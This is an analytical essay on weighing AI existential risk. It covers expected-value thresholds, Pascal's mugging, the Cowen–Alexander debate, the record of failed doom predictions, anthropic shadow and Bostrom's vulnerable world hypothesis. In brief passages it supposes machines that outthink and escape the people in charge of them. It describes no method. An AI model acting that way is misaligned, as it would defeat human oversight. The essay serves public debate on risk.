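Suppose a storm would do 100 units of damage to a shop, and boarding up the windows costs 2 units and prevents all of it. Then C = 2, L = 100 and r = 1, and the owner should board up whenever the chance of a storm is above 2%, even if they don't believe one is coming. At 5%, they will board up unnecessarily 19 times out of 20 but still save an average of 5 units for every 2 they spend.

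If the boards don't work so well, the answer changes quickly:

| Share of the damage the boards prevent (r) | Board up if the chance of a storm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 100%, so never |

With AI, L is enormous, which lowers the threshold for action. But nobody knows r, the share of the risk that any given law, treaty or research programme would remove, and r matters just as much as p. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% but thinks a measure would remove only a hundredth of the risk expects it to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% but thinks the measure would remove a fifth of the risk expects a reduction of 0.2 points, and so has twice as much reason to support it despite putting p(doom) ten times lower.

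The fraction of the risk that a policy removes, r, can also be negative. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk, and a 40% chance of adding a tenth because the work moves somewhere less careful. On average it removes only 2%. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen essentially questioned r, asking whether airstrikes would lower existential risk and whether they would cover data centres in Beijing. Bombing Beijing might start a nuclear war, and that possibility would have to be counted against the policy.

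### Pascal's mugging

The rule has a problem if L can grow without limit. In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem **Pascal's mugging**, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of heaven is worth betting on. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people if he doesn't get it. His victim puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. The expected loss is still 1,000 lives, so under the rule the victim should pay. If the victim becomes more doubtful, the stranger can compensate by threatening more people.

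Philosophers disagree about how to stop tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes from dominating decisions. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain level, and others would limit how much any one outcome can count. Ignoring probability altogether doesn't help, because without some idea of it we can't distinguish the risk from a nuclear reactor from a mugger's far-fetched claim. Germany's ethics committee on energy defended that approach in 2011, arguing that it was no less rational to focus on the size of a possible catastrophe than to multiply size by probability.

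The argument about AI becomes a Pascal's mugging if someone answers every doubt about the probability p by enlarging the loss L, for instance by counting the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. But the argument can be made without counting them. Suppose p is 1%, a measure removes a thousandth of the risk, and only the eight billion people now alive count. The measure would still save 80,000 lives on average. If p were one in a billion, it would save less than a hundredth of a life. So the argument depends on whether there is good reason to put p nearer to 1% than to one in a billion, and a larger L is not a reason to do so.

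### Is deep uncertainty a reason for calm?

In March 2023 Cowen and Scott Alexander argued about what to do if nobody can estimate p at all. Cowen's essay appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argued that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and thought people should "take the plunge". He also argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. He still supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

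Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and that uncertainty would not be comforting.

Alexander then considers stronger versions of the argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that catastrophe has a low base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone. Alexander counters that about a dozen of our ancestor species gave way to a more intelligent successor, and all of them were wiped out. The prehistory is doubtful, but the example shows that the base rate depends on which comparison is chosen. Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of 100 possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. That figure depends on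 how finely the other outcomes are divided, and inventing 100 more harmless reasons for the aliens' visit would not make the Earth any safer. Alexander also rejects the idea that a danger without proof counts as zero. He recalls the doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

All three replies are good. Alexander's rule for total ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but the right number also depends on how they divide up the possibilities. A person who has no idea whether AI will kill everyone, impoverish everyone or enrich everyone can't give each outcome 50%, because the total would be 150%. Alexander says he reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about the question at length, which is what he wants Cowen to do,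 so the estimate doesn't depend on this rule.

Cowen had already answered Alexander by 30 March, when the blog post *AI risks* (2023) listed the contributions so far. In *Thursday assorted links* he called Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He said it left out competition with China, the fact that "this is all happening anyway", and Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty that nobody can put odds on.

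Knightian uncertainty doesn't support Cowen's case, because if nobody can put odds on the outcome, he can't call existential risk a "distant possibility", as he does in the essay, or know that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", as he predicts. Some claims about danger also don't require anyone to foresee the course of history. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* points out that engineers can predict that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down, even if a technology's long-run effects are hard to predict.

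Cowen's other two arguments are better, and they don't depend on p. If AI will arrive whatever Americans do, slowing it down removes little of the risk. If slowing down gives China the lead, it may add to the risk. Someone could accept Alexander's 33% and still follow Cowen's advice. Alexander barely responds to this, beyond joking that obstructing new things is what American society does best.

But these are claims about politics, which has since changed. In 2023 Cowen saw "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC", and thought it would make no difference if everyone there read the warnings. By September 2026 Hinton was briefing senators, and Sanders was pressing for a ban on superintelligence.

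### Warning, acting and believing

Evidence can be good enough for one purpose and too weak for another. Beliefs should depend only on the evidence, whatever the stakes. Confident predictions of doom and confident denials both need strong evidence.

Warning people requires less evidence, because a warning is itself a precaution and usually has few drawbacks, so low odds can justify it. The asteroid network issues a notice at a 1% chance of impact, even for objects far too small to threaten civilisation. People stop listening after too many false alarms, but a 1% chance of a danger to the whole of humanity would be ample reason to warn them. High stakes are a good reason to speak up about a 5% chance, but the warner still has to give the odds honestly and not call it "probable".

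The evidence needed to justify an action depends on what the action costs and how much it reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has probability p and counts as a loss of 10,000. A research programme that costs 1 and removes 1% of the risk is worth funding if p is above 1%. A worldwide halt that costs 200 and removes 30% of the risk is worth it only if p is above about 7%. Someone who puts p at 3% can therefore support the research and oppose the halt without contradiction, which is much like Cowen's position. Someone who puts p at 10% should support the halt, even though they think catastrophe is unlikely.

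Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim more than their policy requires. The claim in their book's title needs evidence that disaster is nearly certain, but much lower odds could justify the halt they campaign for, provided it would work. On these numbers, a halt that removed only 1% of the risk at the same cost would not be worthwhile even if disaster were otherwise certain.

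## Do the failed doom predictions of the past count against this one?

Sceptics often answer warnings about AI with history. People have expected trains, electricity, the atom bomb and overpopulation to bring disaster, they point out, and the world is still here. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Many people have predicted that technology would end civilisation.
2. All of them were wrong.
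3. The prediction that AI will end civilisation is another of the same kind.
4. So it is probably wrong as well.

It can be reasonable to discount a warning because earlier ones were wrong. Someone who has heard the same car alarm go off fifty times for no reason can stay in bed when it goes off again. They can ignore it because it is the same alarm each time and the fifty false alarms definitely happened. With predictions about technology, it is not obvious that the warnings are of the same kind or that the past failures really happened.

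### A century of expected catastrophes

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, an essayist who studies industry, finds almost no popular fear of technological doom before the First World War. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would stop, but the public took little notice. After 1918 the fear was widespread. Trucks and machine guns had killed on a scale that nobody alive had seen, and people reasoned, correctly, that the next war's weapons would be worse. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, spoke of a coming war in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", above all by aircraft. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

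After 1945 people began to predict that a particular technology would destroy them within their own lifetimes. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, whose fallout would stay lethal for years, though nobody built one. In the 1980s the fear was nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Landau-Taylor thinks later evidence has undermined the models behind it, because smoke from the Gulf War's oil fires did not rise as predicted and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared too quickly. But Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

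Other predictions concerned the ordinary workings of industry. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1967 that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" between 1970 and 1985, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's hostile obituary, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). He expanded the argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968). *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added the exhaustion of raw materials and poisoning by pollution. From the late 1980s, activists and novelists went beyond forecasts of global warming to describe an uninhabitable planet.

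Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. Of the 79 forecasts, 48 had passed their date by the end of 2020, and all 48 had failed, according to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones 21 years. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and other people in fewer than half, but forecasts with no stated uncertainty about the date were easier to find online. The best-remembered failures therefore come disproportionately from the least careful forecasters.

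Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Scholars describe something that really would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Somebody then vividly describes it happening within a decade or two, on much looser assumptions, and journalists and film-makers drop whatever caveats remain. The public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest. He thinks fear of AI is at an early stage of this cycle. But he grants that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and that each prediction therefore deserves to be examined on its technical merits.

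### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

Ehrlich lost the best-known bet about any of these predictions. The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, and in 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the bet covered $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals had become cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

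He did not change his mind. Simon, he said, was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and remarks how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. (Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, recorded the remark.)

Simon was partly lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compared only decades that didn't overlap, metal by metal, and got a roughly even split. But she found that prices had hardly moved in over a century, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, which gives little support to the idea that the metals are running out. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, leaves out tungsten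 and finds that by 2024 only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980.

Ritchie calls the bet a poor test of the two men's views, which were about the long run. It has even less to do with the survival of civilisation. Ehrlich's famine forecast is much better evidence against him, because it gave a date by which hundreds of millions of people would starve, and that did not happen.

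People who warn about AI could also use Ehrlich's joke about the falling man who says "so far, so good" as he passes the tenth floor. The man is wrong to feel safe because everyone knows about gravity and can see the pavement. Ehrlich needed similar evidence that a disaster was coming, and so do people who warn about AI. Without that evidence, it is sensible to say "so far, so good".

### How many people predicted the end?

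Far fewer failed predictions count against this one than sceptics suggest. Victorian doctors speculated that the shaking of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric cables after one killed a lineman in public in 1889. Neither group was predicting the end of the world, and the New Yorkers had reason to be afraid.

Many of the lesser fears in these lists were also partly right. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 recalls that LeCun has compared worries about AI to old worries about coffee. But kings feared coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolutions there, and people did. Looms put textile workers out of work, as the workers had predicted. The blogger still thinks these inventions were worth having and did much less harm than people had feared. Even so, anyone who cites these fears as examples of groundless panic has the history wrong.

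Nobody seems to have counted the real predictions of collapse. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marcel2 proposed that somebody fund a list of past cases in which people expected a technology to cause a societal catastrophe, and record whether the people working on the technology were worried too. Landau-Taylor's history contains about six predictions that caught on with the public before AI: industrial war, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution and global warming.

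The past predictions also differ in whether they have been tested. Ehrlich predicted famines by 1985, and they didn't happen. The claim that an all-out nuclear war would end civilisation is conditional, and it hasn't been tested because nobody has fought such a war. Nobody built Szilard's cobalt bomb, which would presumably have been deadly.

### Were the warnings wrong, or did people heed them?

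A prediction can also fail because people act on it. The warning about the ozone layer is the clearest case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

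There is good evidence that the treaty protected the ozone layer. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without it, and in their model about two-thirds of the ozone had gone by 2065. Landau-Taylor mentions the replacement of CFCs as one reason why pollution did not ruin the planet, and says most wealthy countries made cleaner industry compulsory. Governments acted partly because people had warned them, so it is odd to count the outcome as a failure of the warnings.

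The Y2K bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent years repairing their software, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong when the date came.

Defenders of the Y2K repairs argue that testing had exposed real faults, and that the few it missed show what the rest would have done. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But if the repairs prevented a disaster, places that made few of them should have suffered one. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that they did not. Countries that started late and spent little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily, and so did the many small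 businesses that had waited to see what would break. Defenders reply that these countries and businesses depended less on computers and received corrected software that others had paid for. A UN-backed centre also spread the known fixes around the world.

Both sides are probably partly right. The fault was real and somebody had to fix the important systems, but much of the spending was unnecessary, and there was little evidence that planes would fall from the sky. By late 1999 governments were fairly confident that nothing terrible would happen. It was alarmist for a survivalist to announce the collapse of civilisation in December 1999, but not for a programmer to warn in 1990 that a payroll system would fail if nobody fixed it.

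Neither case is very reassuring about AI. Chemists could replace CFCs, and programmers knew how to add two digits to a date, whereas Hubinger says his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency published a more systematic check on how often alarms are false. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books and journals and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted on it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% to 95% on the scale they used) that the risk was not there. For that evidence, they consulted reviews by international bodies first, then national agencies, then journals.

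Only four cases passed. This is how all 88 divide in their list:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created, or would have created, another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were the labelling of the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, the reluctance to allow irradiated food, the response to a disease of American maize in 1971, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, while a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that everyone was being overly alarmist. About 40 million people had the vaccine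 before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still don't think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, since every earlier appearance of a new strain had led to a major epidemic, and that makes it hard to call this false alarm alarmist.

Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that a risk could meet the criteria for "real" even if it did not exist. He complains that Hansen and his colleagues, when they first published their results, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. The list gives him some support, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally regard as safe, among the real dangers.

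The figure of four is also low because of how the study defines a false alarm. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, one of the most damaging false alarms of recent decades, doesn't count because no regulator ever acted on it. Any of the 32 cases that scientists can't settle may well turn out to be harmless too, and if all of them did, the list would hold 36 false alarms and 28 real dangers. The study does show that critics of regulation are too quick to declare an alarm false, since at least some of their favourite examples, including acid rain and the ozone layer, were real. But it can't show that false alarms are rarer than ignored warnings, because nobody drew a fair sample of either. The cases were also decisions about chemicals, medicines and food, so even their true error rate would not be a rate for predictions of human extinction.

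### Is AI the same kind of case?

In an essay about what he calls the "coffeepocalypse", Alexander tries to work out what people mean when they cite past panics as an argument against fears about AI. He first considers the principle that most technologies turn out fine, but notes that people who make the argument also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They may instead mean that predictions of doom have a terrible record because the world has never ended. He objects that most of the failed predictions were of mass death, not extinction, and that mass death does happen, as it did with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

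Alexander next considers whether the coffee example is only a plea for humility. If people were wrong about coffee, they could be wrong about AI. That is true, but it refutes only someone who claims to be 100% certain. Or the speaker might be using the example to remind listeners of many other panics that came to nothing. The speaker must then also show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander lists neglected dangers too, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. Finally, he suggests that each failed panic might be a small piece of evidence, to be added to others. It would be if somebody had picked the panics at random. An example that a sceptic went looking for only confirms the well-known fact that at least one panic was needless.

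Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander used to find this a helpful warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but now he can't see how it is any better than the coffee argument.

Alexander ends by saying that he doesn't know what these people are thinking. Landau-Taylor's essay suggests a better answer than any he considers. If there is a steady demand for stories of technological doom, people will keep producing and believing them whether or not the danger is real. Widespread fear of AI is then weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because people would probably be afraid even if it weren't. But the demand for such stories doesn't affect whether a specific technical argument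 is sound.

It also matters whether the argument comes from people who know the subject. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists examined the risk and agreed there was no danger. AI researchers have not agreed that AI is safe, and some of the people who built the technology are among the most worried. Warnings about AI are therefore less like most popular panics than like those of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control. He warned in the middle of the twentieth century that the dominance of machines was coming "nearer and nearer". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that newspapers took his warnings seriously because of his expertise. Machines have not taken over since, so experts can also raise false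 alarms, or at least very early ones.

### What the record is worth in numbers

Someone who accepts the comparison anyway can turn it into a probability with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The rule comes from treating every underlying rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the first trial, then adjusting for the results. If 50 predictions of doom have failed and none has come true, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/52, or about 2%.

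The result depends heavily on how many predictions somebody counts:

| Failed predictions (no successes) | Chance that the next comes true |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| 50 | 1/52, or about 1.9% |
| 500 | 1/502, or about 0.2% |

Landau-Taylor's history contains six serious, popular predictions of collapse that failed. A sceptic who counts only those gets a figure slightly above the 10% that caused a stir in September 2026. Getting a low figure means counting a great many obscure or trivial predictions too, and a figure of 0.01% would require 9,998 failures.

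The 1/52 figure is also only a starting point, set before considering any evidence about AI itself. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is about 5.7 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would raise the probability from 1/52 to 10%. Raising it to 95% would take evidence that is about 970 times more likely. The failed predictions are therefore a much bigger problem for someone who is nearly certain of doom than for Hubinger.

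None of these numbers is very reliable, because the rule's assumptions fit the case badly. The rule treats the predictions as repeated trials with the same fixed chance of success. But a shortage of coal and a machine cleverer than any human are not equally likely to end civilisation, and if technology grows more destructive, later predictions are more likely to come true than earlier ones. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but explosions, fallout and nuclear winter might count as three failed predictions or one, and Ehrlich's repeated warnings could be counted as several. These faults mostly make the record look more reassuring than it is. The rule's starting point makes it look less reassuring, because it gives the first prediction of doom a 50% chance of being right, which is far too high.

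### Nobody records an extinction

Another reason to doubt the record is that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck note, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

This is an example of **observer selection**, in which the evidence people can see depends on their being alive to see it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the consequences in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption that kills everyone nine times out of ten. Eruptions strike 500 planets and leave survivors on only 50. The other 500 are untouched, so 550 planets still have people on them, and only 50 of those, about 9%, have had an eruption. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from the records of all 550 planets would get 9%, when it was really 50%. The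 deadlier the disaster, the larger the error, and if eruptions always killed everyone, no surviving planet would have one in its past.

Critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that survivors are misled in this way. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose that 1,000 planets are safe, and that another 1,000 are so dangerous that nine in ten lose all their people. That leaves people on 1,000 safe planets and only 100 dangerous ones, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they are on should think it ten times as likely to be safe as dangerous. The philosopher John Leslie compared such a survivor to a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

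The critics have the stronger argument here, at least when people don't know how dangerous their world is, because people do learn something about a risk by living through it. But they learn only about the risks they have lived through. Humanity has survived volcanoes for some 300,000 years and nuclear weapons for about 80, but it has no experience yet of living with superintelligence.

Observer selection also doesn't excuse most of the failed predictions. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have been alive to remember it. Survivors can count near misses too, and these make the absence of nuclear war less reassuring. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction.

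### Is our own time special?

The essayist Freddie deBoer makes a version of the historical argument that doesn't depend on failed predictions. *The Temporal Copernican Principle* takes the idea from astronomy that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe and applies it to time. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, a 100-year life covers a tiny part of the total (he says 0.33%, but it is 0.033%). DeBoer argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important events in history fell within that life, and that people naturally tend to think their own time matters most because they are living in it. He doesn't rule out that someone could live in a special time, but says such a claim needs extraordinary evidence.

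Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that deBoer's argument works only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. Other events depend on how many people are alive, and about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions and man-made disasters depend on technology, and a large share of technological progress is recent. The closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably the Petrov incident, which happened in deBoer's own lifetime. DeBoer's arithmetic would make that timing an extraordinary fluke, but it is unsurprising because the incident could not have happened without modern technology.

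Alexander then tries to calculate the odds properly. Using figures for growth and productivity, he estimates about a 15% chance that the greatest advance in history so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. Changes on the scale of farming or the Industrial Revolution have happened twice, so he doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another in one lifetime. For an apocalypse he suggests "maybe 7%", with a question mark. He is right to count by technological progress rather than by years, but these figures are very rough. The 30% assumes that revolutions will keep arriving at the same rate for each unit of progress. The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, and Alexander concedes that it measures how surprised people should be if the world ended now, not how likely that is.

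His main point, which doesn't depend on the calculations, is that direct evidence quickly outweighs a starting probability of this kind. Few people are born in Los Angeles, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that low probability. One of deBoer's readers made the point more bluntly, saying that plane crashes are very rare, but the statistic is no comfort to passengers who have just watched a wing come off.

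DeBoer answered in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think they lived in extraordinary times. But those people were largely right, because industry was transforming the world around them. He also argued that technological growth has slowed since about 1970, and that daily life changed far more between 1910 and 1960 than in the fifty years after. This second objection is better because it challenges the claim that progress is still speeding up, and doesn't depend on how unlikely it is that we happen to live in extraordinary times.

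In a later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer wrote that people throughout history have believed in a coming end or a great deliverance, and that each new group of believers thinks it is the exception because it is cleverer than those before. That is a fair complaint about anyone whose only defence is that they are cleverer. But if someone points to a relevant difference, such as machines that might outthink the people in charge of them, deBoer needs to show what is wrong with that argument.

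Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer has since offered Alexander a bet that the American economy will stay basically normal through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. Those terms are much easier to check than most claims about AI, but like the price of tungsten, they are a short-run substitute for the real question. A normal economy in 2029 would count against Coxon, who feared that the situation might be out of control by the end of 2027, but Hubinger's ten-year forecast would still have more than seven years to run.

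## Is rapid technological change a reason for concern or for calm?

We can judge whether technology is dangerous more directly by looking at its effects on people so far than by counting failed predictions. Most of those effects have been good.

### The argument from progress

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) documents long-term gains in health, wealth and safety. He put world life expectancy at 71.4 years in 2015. Covid cut it to about 71 in 2021, but the UN's estimate for 2024 was above 73, more than double the figure for 1900. Over 40% of children died before age five in 1800, compared with fewer than 4% in 2023. Floods, droughts, earthquakes and other natural disasters killed about half a million people a year in the 1920s and about a tenth as many in recent decades, although the population has quadrupled. Famine is now rare outside war zones, and the famines that UN-backed monitors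 confirmed in Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025 both happened during wars.

Julian Simon, who won the bet with Ehrlich over metal prices, thought things improve because of how people respond to scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less of it or invents a substitute. Simon (1996), in *The Ultimate Resource 2*, called the human imagination the resource behind all the others. According to a review from FEE, a free-market think tank, he also thought that shortages generally leave people better off than if they had never occurred, because the new knowledge outlasts the shortage.

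Simon made this conditional on freedom. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, quotes his view that the world's real problem is "lack of political and economic freedom". His theory also depends on a price rising before the damage happens. Copper would get more expensive for years before it ran out, but no price rises as a laboratory comes closer to accidentally releasing a deadly virus. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* calls trust in technological solutions "a leap of faith" and blames a "horizon bias", the tendency to think that anything people can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach. The same bias could mislead people who warn about AI, if they expect superintelligence soon mainly because they can imagine it.

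Wealth and knowledge also make people safer. In January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed well over 100,000 people. The next month an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. Haiti's death toll was higher partly because the earthquake struck beside the capital, but Chile could also afford strong buildings and had inspectors to insist on them.

People also die when progress slows. About 6.3 million children under five died in 2013, and about 4.8 million in 2023. If progress had been ten years behind, roughly 1.5 million more would have died in 2023 alone. According to *Accelerating to Where?* in The New Atlantis, the policy writer James Pethokoukis blames precautionary thinking, including the turn against nuclear power, for part of the slowdown in American progress since the early 1970s. Coal supplied much of the electricity that reactors might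 have, and it kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does.

This is a strong reason not to slow technology in general, but a weaker reason to hurry the newest inventions, because most of the children who survived owed their lives to vaccines, mosquito nets and other cheap measures that already existed and had finally reached them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

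Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), agrees that the effect of technology so far has been "overwhelmingly positive", but thinks humanity has been lucky. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

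Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know that when they began. He imagines that a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. Millions of people could then destroy a city, and a few would do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. No government could prevent this by confiscating all the world's glass.

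Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Devastation on that scale would be terrible, but much less severe than an existential catastrophe.

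An invention could bring this about in several ways:

- It could let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as the glass-and-battery bomb would.
- It could reward a state for attacking first, for example by making enemy submarines easy to find.
- It could tempt billions of people into small harms that add up, as a much worse form of global warming might.
- It could have a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

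Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His view is fair, but it is not an estimate of the risk from AI or any other particular invention.

Bostrom's remedy has attracted as much attention as the danger. He describes a world in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. A government with that power might be impossible to remove, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that such measures have serious drawbacks but deliberately leaves them out of his analysis, so the paper can't settle whether the surveillance would be better than the danger it is meant to prevent.

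### Power, wisdom and speed

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the trouble is that people's power to destroy has grown faster than their wisdom, and he quotes Carl Sagan's remark that people have "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". As an example, he notes that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with nearly all of the risk coming from human activity.

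Wisdom is hard to measure, and some of the evidence counts against Ord's view. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and as Bostrom points out, only nine states have them. But avoiding nuclear war took a good deal of luck, as the Petrov incident showed.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has two premises. The first is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began. The second is that rapid, dramatic change is hard to steer, especially when powerful groups want different things. It concludes that the result might be very bad for people. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on any particular story about killer machines.

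The second premise is plausible. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and American law did not require new cars to have seat belts until 1968. A society that takes sixty years to respond to an obvious danger will struggle with one that changes every few months. The first premise is more doubtful, and sceptics who regard AI as a normal technology reject it because they expect AI to spread slowly. Also, the conclusion is only that a bad outcome is *possible*. Change can turn out well even if nobody steers it precisely, as industrialisation eventually did for most people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that this was not automatic, and in MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?*, Acemoglu says that deliberate decisions have always affected who gained and lost from a technology.

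### The Collingridge dilemma

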